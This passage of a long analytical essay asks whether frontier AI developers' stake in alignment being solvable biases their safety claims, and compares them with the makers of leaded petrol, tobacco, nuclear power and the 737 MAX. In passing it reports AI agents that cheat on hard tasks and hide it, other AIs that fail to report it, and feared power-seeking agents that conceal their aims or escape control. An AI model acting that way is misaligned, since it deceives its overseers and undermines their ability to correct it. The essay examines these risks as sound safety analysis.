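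Mowshowitz summarises the reply. Amodei regards the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that predates the call for pacing, and defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then gives a list of his own, which he says far outweighs Calvin's:

- Anthropic backed California's AI transparency law, SB 53, when regulation was politically risky for the company, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
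- It put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed the release of Mythos.
- It clashed with the Department of War.
- It supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It published extensive safety reports, and Amodei's essay calling for regulation.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that legitimate outside considerations, some of which the public can't see, forced it to make several of them. Amodei himself points out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice.

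The list is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic only pretends to care about safety, and it counts against Thompson's thesis to the extent that Anthropic made the sacrifices freely. It is much weaker evidence against the dependence argument. Every item supports Anthropic's view of itself as the careful developer that ought to be at the frontier, and none required the company to say anything that would undermine its reason for being there. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence came closer to undermining that reason, but he was speaking for himself.

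## The case that dependence need not mean bias

Developers may need to believe that alignment is solvable in time and also have good grounds for believing it. Surgeons similarly need to believe that operations help people, and most operations do. Developers have four replies to the charge of bias: many of their staff held the belief before they joined, outsiders can check technical claims regardless of who makes them, developers publish evidence against themselves, and some of their critics depend on much the same belief.

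### People who believed it first

Some prominent people at frontier developers worried about AI for years before there was much money in it. If they also thought alignment was solvable back then, their agreement today is a selection effect, and working there need not have changed their minds.

This defends their honesty better than their accuracy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) considers several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one agent needs to overestimate the benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that founding a new frontier lab would make the world worse, and that each of ten independent groups of careful altruists has a 15% chance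 of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake and sincerely founds a lab is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction, which the most over-optimistic bidder tends to win. Bidders who know this can protect themselves by bidding less. A founder could similarly ask how many equally well-informed people considered starting a lab and decided against it.

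The comparison only partly fits AI. The curse does the most harm when nothing would happen unless the optimist acted, but several companies would be building frontier AI for commercial reasons whatever the altruists decided. A mistaken founder would therefore add to an existing danger.

A group selected in this way may also struggle to notice that it is wrong. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's explanation. People who hear an unusual claim listen to one round of arguments, and those who are unconvinced leave. The rest hear the next round, and so on. If there are five rounds and 80% of listeners accept each one, about a third accept them all. Whether or not the claim is true, the people in that third find that everyone who has heard the whole case agrees with it, and they can say of any sceptic that four out of five people who heard the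 same argument found it convincing.

The same selection effect applies to pessimists. The people who have worked through every argument that superintelligence will kill everyone are mostly those whom the first few arguments persuaded. One commenter on the post had tried to avoid this by reading critics of those arguments, and grew more worried over four years because the critics seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that as evidence but thinks this approach can provide only a limited amount, since selection effects are so hard to remove.

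A like-minded group can still discover a mistake if its members make predictions that could turn out wrong. A company's staff could write down which kinds of misbehaviour they expect from the next model and how far training will reduce them. If their models repeatedly turn out worse than predicted, that should worry them, however much they agree with each other. This is a much better test of their understanding of the next model than of their hopes for superintelligence.

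Keeping pessimists on the staff also helps, and Anthropic has some. But recruitment may be making the staff more uniform. After Leike left OpenAI for basically the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that showing a commitment to safety was becoming important for attracting researchers. If safety-minded researchers all choose the same company, they mostly hear from each other. Carlsmith lists groupthink and reluctance to criticise Anthropic among the possible downsides of concentrating them there, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem.

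### Checking the claim instead of the speaker

A developer's motives don't settle whether its technical claims are true. A builder has an interest in saying that a bridge is safe, but an inspector can test it by driving loaded lorries across it.

Outsiders can test claims about present models, and the results don't always favour the developers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes its author's experience running AI agents on very difficult, long tasks. The agents quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their output, and other AIs that continued the work typically didn't report it either. These problems mostly arose on harder tasks that a program can't easily check, so a developer's standard tests could easily miss them.

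Claims about future systems vary in how far anyone can check them now. If a developer offers a mathematical proof that a training method is safe under certain conditions, others can check the proof today and argue separately about whether real training would meet those conditions. Researchers can also imitate a future problem, for example by having a weak model supervise a stronger one to study how people might supervise a superintelligence. The results apply to the future problem only to the extent that the imitation resembles it.

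The hardest claim to check is still that a system much more capable than people will behave well. Using AI to solve alignment wouldn't avoid this difficulty because, as Carlsmith points out, it would require rapid progress in a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures".

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in alignment theory. So the reply works well for claims about current models but badly for the claim that alignment can be solved in time, which matters most to a safety rationale. Until better tests exist, listeners have to judge that claim partly by who is making it and whether they were likely to say anything different.

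### When a developer reports bad news

Developers also say things that don't help them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the then-unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Outsiders could hardly have found this out. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk from its own models, and Hubinger has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

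Pachocki explained in technical detail why OpenAI's alignment methods might fail. Besides the problem of generalisation, he described a weakness in using training data that encourages well-intentioned thinking. If developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki also warned that progress on alignment might not outpace progress in capability by enough.

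Political scientists have studied why statements like these deserve extra weight. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that leaders can learn something from a biased adviser that a neutral one couldn't tell them. When an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, that warns leaders the policy may be harmful. The argument follows a model from Calvert (1985), *The value of biased information*.

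Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements swayed voters less when the paper already leaned towards the candidate. According to Brown University (2011), the New York Times' endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch to him, and the Dallas Morning News' endorsement of George W. Bush did no better. The surprising endorsements, from the Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post, had the largest effects. This shows how readers respond to surprising endorsements, but not that those endorsements were wiser.

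The arithmetic explains why an admission can be worth more than a reassurance. Imagine a company that needs alignment to be solvable even more badly than the one in the earlier example. The numbers are again invented, and the listener again starts with a belief of 50%. The company would call alignment solvable 95% of the time if it is and 85% of the time if it isn't. With even odds at the start, the listener's belief after hearing this should be

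95 / (95 + 85) ≈ 53%

An independent assessor has less at stake than a developer. If alignment is solvable in time, there is a 90% chance that such an assessor would say so. If it is not, there is still a 30% chance that the assessor would say it is.

| Speaker | Belief if the speaker calls alignment solvable | Belief if the speaker declines to |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 53% | 25% |
| Independent assessor | 75% | 12.5% |

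The company's reassurance raises the listener's belief by only three percentage points, because the company would probably have offered it anyway. If the company stays silent, belief falls by 25 points. The assessor's refusal is even stronger evidence in this example, because the company has a 5% chance of staying silent even if alignment is solvable, perhaps out of caution. If that chance were 1%, the company's silence would cut the listener's belief to about 6% and would be stronger evidence than the assessor's refusal.

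None of this requires anyone at the company to be dishonest. A company that had hired sincere optimists might say "solvable" in 85% of the cases where alignment isn't solvable. The discount applies only to the company's claims. If the company publishes an experiment that other people can repeat, they can judge the result directly.

#### Bad news that suits the company

Many admissions that alignment is difficult harm a developer's interests less than they seem to. A company that sells solutions to a problem benefits when people take the problem seriously, and a developer that justifies its work on safety grounds needs alignment to be difficult. If a developer has a 90% chance of calling alignment "hard and unsolved" whether or not it can be solved in time, the statement should not change anyone's estimate of whether it can.

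Candour can also improve a company's reputation with recruits, customers and regulators. If Vendrov is right that Anthropic makes sacrifices to look good, publishing unflattering results may be one of them. Pachocki's essay also contained a favourable claim, that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Kahn reports that OpenAI released the essay around the same time as an account of how AI was speeding up its own research. A company can make a true and important admission without committing itself to change anything.

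In the discussion under Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, one participant suggested that employees who own shares might be more credible when they warn of danger, because the warning goes against their financial interest. Another thought this would work inside a company, where an employee can tell colleagues that stopping would lower the value of everyone's shares, including their own. It works less well in public, since outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many assume that even talk of human extinction is advertising.

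The most informative admissions are therefore those that would weaken the company's own case for building frontier AI. Anthropic's safety rationale is consistent with alignment being difficult. It is much harder to reconcile with having no plan for superintelligence, and an admission that the company's methods will not work in time would destroy it. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that its methods will not work in time.

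### LawZero depends on it too

Bengio wants safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies, but he also leads an organisation, LawZero, that depends on safe AI being possible. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he created the non-profit to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, after frontier models had begun to deceive, cheat and hack. LawZero would lose most of its purpose if nobody could build safe AI in time.

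LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls *Scientist AI*. 80,000 Hours (2026) explains the idea in a summary of an interview with him, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. Bengio thinks that training today's models to imitate people and then to give answers people reward inevitably gives them goals nobody intended. LawZero instead wants to train a model to judge how probable statements are, using data that separates hard facts, such as proofs and measurements, from things people have merely said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the model should infer that they hold a false belief. It could then act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely each proposed action is to do harm and rejecting the dangerous ones. Bengio has more recently worked on turning the same kind of model into an agent.

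His confidence has grown. In the interview, recorded in April 2026, he attributed this mostly to about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which such a system would have only a "vanishingly small" probability of doing something bad of its own accord. In October, Bengio wrote that he had "never been more confident" that we are on a path to AI that stays under human control. He was also asking researchers to join him and said he had a plan to secure billions more in funding.

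A critic of Anthropic would call this suspicious, because a founder has become more optimistic about the claim that justifies his organisation and says so while recruiting. LawZero also needs outside support, and a full frontier-scale model would cost billions. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the spring. LawZero (2026) puts the Canadian and German commitment at up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that part of this money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

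But a founder who had made real progress would also become more optimistic. Anyone can check Bengio's proofs if he publishes them, whatever he needs to believe, but he had not yet done so in April. Other people will still have to find out whether real training can meet the conditions the proofs assume. Critics doubt that the method would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. The same doubt about timing applies to Anthropic and OpenAI.

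Bengio responds to the worry about timing by arguing that the stakes justify the attempt even without a guarantee. This is a version of the weak argument, which requires only some chance of success, but he has publicly expressed much more confidence than that.

Unlike the companies, LawZero has no shareholders who would lose money if Bengio changed his mind. If its method fails in the laboratory, the world loses some money and researchers' time, whereas a frontier developer that is wrong about alignment will have helped build dangerous systems. The difference in harm would shrink if LawZero succeeded in building very capable AI. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might reason better than current models, and he acknowledges that someone could remove its guardrails.

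Bengio and Amodei both depend on safe AI being possible, so the case for trusting Bengio more has to rest on their other incentives and on the evidence for their methods. Because Bengio believes loss of control is avoidable, he now worries most that a small group will use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship, which he thinks is more likely. If his method failed, that shift would not be a good reason to worry less about alignment.

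### How one worried insider weighed the pressures

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, and he took the possibility of bias unusually seriously. Anthropic does not appear to have hired him for his optimism. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

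He also didn't think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and found that it relied on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. He thought more highly of the plan than some prominent critics did, but still considered it "nowhere near good enough", and working through it had made him more pessimistic.

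In his view, the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable reason for a company to build it is that someone else might build it anyway. He also thought he could rightly work at Anthropic even if the company was bad for the world, provided his own work did enough good.

One reader said the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" yet reached the opposite conclusion. Another reader posted an automated review with a more serious criticism, that Carlsmith had not explored enough how rationalisation might lead many safety-minded researchers to similar justifications for joining companies they consider dangerous. Each of them can argue that the company will exist without them and that their work will help. Some may be right, but the company benefits from everyone who finds the argument convincing.

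Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can write what he likes on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said that if it kept him from writing as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He has published further essays while working at Anthropic, including *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which suggests that the agreement is working.

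Carlsmith was less strict about money. A reader asked why he would accept shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, a conclusion that could cost him a fortune. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to be able to donate money, but also to have freedom and security himself and to help his family.

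Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the value of their shares had only a tiny effect on their judgement. They were more worried about the influence of their social environment, their stable, high-status job and the appeal of being in the know. A reader objected that people can't observe everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. If the employee is right, giving up shares would remove only a small part of the bias. Friendships at work could still influence safety staff, and a company can't prevent that as easily as it can pay them entirely in cash.

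Carlsmith also expected his colleagues to influence him. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, but would not promise to resist every argument that brought him closer to Anthropic's. That seems reasonable, since an insider may learn things that ought to change his mind. But he may find it hard to tell whether good evidence or his friends persuaded him. His best protection may be the many views he published before he started. If his estimate of the danger falls over the next few years while those of similar researchers outside the companies do not, he will have to explain what he learned at Anthropic that they could not have learned elsewhere.

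## Industries whose permission to operate rested on their own safety claims

Like AI developers, companies in other industries have depended on safety claims that outsiders could hardly check. An industry's *permission to operate* is whatever allows it to keep selling a risky product, whether a legal licence or just the tolerance of customers, neighbours and officials. The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, the operators of Japan's nuclear plants and the builders of airliners all needed the public to believe that their products were safe enough.

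The safety claim turned out to be badly wrong in the first three industries. In aviation it mostly held until the Boeing 737 MAX. These cases can show how safety claims go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody holds an official inquiry into a product that proved as safe as its makers said.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed manufacturers to build more efficient ones. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923, although lead was well known to be poisonous. By May 1925 at least 11 men had died from making or handling the additive. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington.

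According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), the Surgeon General said that no federal law gave him power over the lead additive in petrol, even if it proved harmful. He did not expect to need that power, because the makers had assured him that they would act. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the company distributing the additive, said it would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone showed that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public. But he said nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions".

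Historians call this the *Kehoe rule*, under which people may keep using a product until somebody proves it harmful. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting the additive in all of America's petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year, and thought somebody should first prove this was not poisonous.

Aub's rule is difficult to apply because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every way. But Kehoe's rule put the whole risk of delay on the public. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the historian Alan Loeb points out that the company did well either way. If leaded petrol was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the proof would take many years.

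Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that the makers had asked him to investigate in 1922, then dropped the matter after he and others insisted on working freely. A company representative replied that the company had gone to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

The delegates could not even agree on what the existing results meant. Kehoe had found no more lead in the excreta of men exposed to leaded petrol than in those of men with no known exposure, which he took as reassuring. David Edsall of Harvard thought Kehoe's method must be faulty, because ordinary people rarely excreted lead at all. A Yale scientist concluded that leaded petrol had already contaminated everybody, although Kehoe had recruited his unexposed men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said the fuel had never been sold.

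They also disagreed about whether anyone could learn the effects of leaded petrol without selling it. A Pennsylvania official argued that a study of garage workers would need garages to keep using the fuel. Haven Emerson of Columbia answered that researchers could supply some garages for a trial without reopening sales to the whole country. He and a colleague proposed that sales stay suspended until a committee reported. The company's spokesman, Frank Howard, was inclined to agree that sales should stop for now, but said he would "object most strenuously" to the conference taking such action. The delegates instead praised the company's own decision to pause sales. The company said its board had decided this "without any pressure whatsoever". The Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) later recorded that the Surgeon General had suggested the pause.

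The conference insisted on public funding for the committee's study. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol under proper regulations. But they had only about seven months, and they warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that their study could not detect. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

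The Public Health Service left the follow-up to the industry. Nriagu describes how the lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid his salary and most of his research costs. Kehoe boasted that the laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead. By the early 1970s, American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times Aub's estimate. A month before the conference, Henderson had predicted in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* that the harm would grow so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

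The geochemist Clair Patterson mounted the first effective challenge in 1965. Kehoe had compared people with one another and concluded that some lead in the body was normal, but this method could not detect contamination that affected everyone. Patterson used geochemistry to estimate how much lead people would carry without industry, and found that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much.

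In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives. The agency had commissioned an assessment of airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences, but *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the EPA did not rely on the assessment because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. When the EPA ordered reductions in lead, additive makers sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), holding that the agency could act on "a significant risk of harm", a standard between Kehoe's and Aub's. The court also wrote that the industry had for years "refused to accept the developing evidence".

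Scientists now think that no level of lead is safe. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes both millions of premature deaths and damage to children's intelligence to leaded petrol.

Some of the industry's conduct looks dishonest. Historian Bill Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses executives of falsely claiming that they had no alternative to lead. Ethyl's own president had told the 1925 conference that alcohol, for one, could prevent knocking. But the system could work without dishonest scientists. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the polluters' helpers as intelligent, often well-meaning people who thought they knew best how to manage the problem.

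### Tobacco

Cigarette makers never controlled the evidence as fully, because outside doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1939. On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American companies met in a New York hotel. They feared that two new studies could threaten the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the help of a public relations firm.

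The following month the tobacco companies published the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to support research into the question. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits John Hill, head of the companies' public relations firm, with persuading the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies could then fund sceptics and create controversy among scientists.

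In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking and disease between 1953 and 1964. But she found that tobacco companies had falsely denied a link between the two while acknowledging it in internal documents. In 1954 the companies could honestly have said that the evidence was worrying but incomplete.

The tobacco companies chose to prolong doubt about whether smoking was harmful. A 1972 memo by an industry public relations man, quoted in Judge Kessler's judgment and reproduced by SourceWatch, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Kessler found that companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents to protect themselves from lawsuits and regulation (reproduced in Blackstone Today, 2009). The companies argued that their pledges in the Frank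 Statement were true when they made them and that they had kept them, but Kessler found them liable for fraud.

The tobacco industry's scientific claim failed fairly quickly. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and by 1964, ten years after the Frank Statement, a Surgeon General's report reflected a consensus that smoking causes disease. Leaded petrol, by contrast, survived for half a century. Tobacco companies still kept their permission to operate, partly by offering voluntary restraint. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements in Britain were ineffective. They promoted the agreements to head off regulation and gain access to governments.

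Kessler disbanded several of the industry's trade and research associations and required the companies to keep publishing internal documents, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al.* She also ordered them to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, these ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, more than sixty years after the advertisement that began the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the Justice Department was pleased with the verdict but disappointed that it did not get everything it had sought.

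### Japanese nuclear power

Japan's power companies and officials long assured people living near nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen there. These assurances, which critics call the *safety myth*, made improvements awkward, because a company that installed equipment to cope with a severe accident would be admitting that one was possible.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. The number of residents forced from their homes peaked at 160,000, according to the International House of Japan (2026).

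An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators had told operators that they need not consider the general danger of a plant losing all power, then asked the operators to write the justification for this.

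The Fukushima commission called the relationship between TEPCO and its regulators *regulatory capture*, meaning that the regulators served the industry they were supposed to control. TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they would weaken its position in lawsuits. Regulators were reluctant to write any because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. The commission called the accident "manmade" and, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, blamed organisations and the regulatory system more than any individual's incompetence.

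In October 2012 TEPCO's internal reform task force acknowledged that the company could have prepared better. Staff had feared that new measures against severe accidents would make local people doubt the safety of existing plants and encourage lawsuits. Some also feared the company would have to shut its reactors until the measures were in place.

Those fears were realistic. After the safety myth collapsed, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, and no reactor in the country ran for almost two years from September 2013. Because TEPCO knew its permission to operate depended on the claim that its reactors were safe, it had a reason to avoid work that might have made them safe.

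### Commercial aviation and the 737 MAX

Everyone knows that planes sometimes crash, so an airline does not have to claim that its planes cannot. A crash is also public within hours. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. Pilots can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system, and the FAA will usually not penalise them for an unintentional violation that they report promptly.

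Pilots therefore risk fairly little by admitting a problem, and investigators learn about many faults before anyone dies. Commercial flying has become very safe over decades of such reporting.

Aircraft certification depends on an independent check of each new design before passengers fly in it, but the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. In preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) called this an inherent conflict of interest.

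The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. A faulty reading from one sensor could trigger it repeatedly. These activations contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but that these never reached the FAA. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report, as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737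 MAX crashes* (2020).

Admitting problems normally had few serious consequences in aviation, but Boeing had made candour about MCAS expensive for itself. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. The committee concluded that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America.

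The FAA's head denied that the certification system was broken, and the agency told reporters that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. That record was very good, but it had built up over many designs and could not show that Boeing's own employees would catch a fault in the 737 MAX.

Investigation after the crashes worked much better than certification before them. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and tightened control over their authorised representatives. The false assurance about the MAX lasted less than two years in service, less time than in the other industries, but 346 people died in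 the crashes.

### Why some safety claims were easier to check

The table compares the four industries with the catastrophe that AI developers most fear, a loss of control over a very capable system.

| Industry | Who measured the harm? | How soon did it appear? | Could society survive a failure and learn from it? | Did admitting a problem threaten permission to operate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Mainly scientists the industry paid | Over years, mixed with lead from other sources | Yes | Yes, if the problem was exhaust fumes |
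| Tobacco | Independent doctors and the industry | After decades of smoking | Yes | Yes, or so the companies feared |
| Japanese nuclear power | Operators and a captured regulator | Within days, but only after a rare accident | Yes, at great cost | Yes |
| Aviation | Independent investigators | At once | Yes | Usually not |
| Frontier AI (loss of control) | Mainly developers, with some outside evaluators | Perhaps only once systems are very capable | Perhaps not | Depends on the admission |

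Independent measurement mattered most where the harm was slow. A plane crash was obvious to anyone, but it took a specialist to notice that a whole population had been absorbing lead. Outside doctors established the harm of smoking before the tobacco companies did, partly because they could compare smokers with millions of non-smokers. The harm from leaded exhaust was harder to detect this way because almost everyone in America breathed it.

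Fast, visible harm is not enough if it is also rare. Suppose that an activity has gone well *n* times in a row, and that each attempt carried the same independent risk *p*. Statisticians often treat a risk as compatible with a clean record if it would have produced that record at least 5% of the time. The highest such risk satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. After a million flights without a crash, the risk is probably below three in a million per flight. Fifty reactors that ran for 25 years without a meltdown would give only 1,250 reactor-years. That record would be compatible with a risk of 0.24% per reactor each year, or about an 11% chance that at least one of the fifty melts down in any given year. Decades without a disaster could thus sustain a safety myth even if the danger was quite high.

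### Where AI differs

A developer that had released ten generations of models without a catastrophe would have a much shorter record, which by the same calculation would be compatible with a 26% risk of catastrophe per generation. Even that is too generous, because the calculation assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely when each generation is more capable than the last. A track record can therefore provide almost no reassurance about the harm that developers most fear.

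Aviation's way of learning from accidents also requires that people survive to apply the lessons. AI developers can investigate smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, much as aviation investigators study near misses. This would help if a catastrophe grew out of faults that had already caused minor incidents, but much less if a system behaved well until it was capable enough to escape control.

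AI developers are far more open about the danger than the tobacco companies were. Kessler's judgment relied on private documents that contradicted the companies' public denials, whereas the heads of alignment research at Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that the problem is unsolved. Critics who compare AI companies to tobacco companies therefore need to show more than a financial motive.

Leaded petrol is a closer comparison. Ethyl never denied that its concentrated fluid was poisonous. It withdrew the fluid from garages, recommended gas masks for workers and paused sales. But it resisted the idea that lead in exhaust fumes endangered the public, because any measure that removed that danger would have ended its business. Similarly, an AI developer can stay in business while admitting dangers that a careful company could manage. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than Ethyl but stopped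 short of calling alignment unsolvable in time.

Developers who warn about AI can improve their safety methods more easily than TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators could. A company that has always called its safety work incomplete can add safeguards without contradicting itself. When Anthropic delayed its next training run to improve security and alignment, it did not have to explain why its earlier precautions had been inadequate.

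The dispute between Kehoe and Aub has also recurred in AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy of allowing for the worst until the evidence ruled it out resembles Aub's rule, while Amodei's later promise to stop if he changes his mind is closer to Kehoe's. Miles Brundage's objection to OpenAI's burden of proof is essentially an objection to Kehoe's rule. That rule works only if convincing evidence can emerge before the harm occurs and the people who have to act on it would recognise it. Ethyl promised in 1925 to stop as soon as anyone proved a danger, and fifty years later it argued in court that nobody had proved one.

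## How developers' claims compare with independent assessments

If relying on the claim that alignment is solvable in time biases developers, what they say about alignment should be more hopeful than what informed outsiders say, and should change slowly in response to bad news. Anthropic is the easiest company to test this way because it has rated the danger from its own models several times since October 2025, and METR has reviewed many of those ratings. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also gave every developer a reason to reconsider its views.

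### Estimates inside and outside the companies

Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic and published a version about a month later, in November 2025. Leike, Kaplan and Olah were among those he thanked for comments. Unlike the tobacco companies, Anthropic's researchers were telling the public much the same thing they told each other, at least on this subject.

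The essay also shows how one insider's estimates moved. At the start of 2024 Hubinger had described three ways in which training might go wrong, and had given each a chance of being a catastrophic problem:

- Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning accidentally favours a misaligned *persona*, one of the many characters that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Heavy training on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power and hides its aims (20–25%).

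By November 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors as they grew. He accepted this good news but did not think it addressed the third danger, which still worried him most. If the three dangers are independent and his other two estimates did not change, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic fell only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

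Leike was more hopeful, but in early 2026 Transformer quoted him warning that "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." The warning is some evidence against the suspicion that he says what suits Anthropic, because he could easily have claimed more given the good audit results at the time.

In September 2026, Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's resignation post and estimated the risk of extinction at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his support made the warning far more explosive. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, however, he called the risk from existing models "low", the word Anthropic was also using by then.

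Some outsiders give lower figures than these insiders do:

| Who | Estimate | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dalrymple, UK research agency | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, if countries coordinate and invest heavily in safety |

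These people were answering different questions, so we can't rank them by optimism. Outsiders such as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic than anyone in the table. But Anthropic's staff fall well inside the range of informed opinion, which fits honest disagreement better than strong bias.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because a developer whose rationale depends on AI being dangerous has little to lose by giving a high estimate of the danger. Its claims about its own models are a harder test, since it is always convenient for the developer to conclude that their risk is low.

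### Anthropic's ratings before the incident

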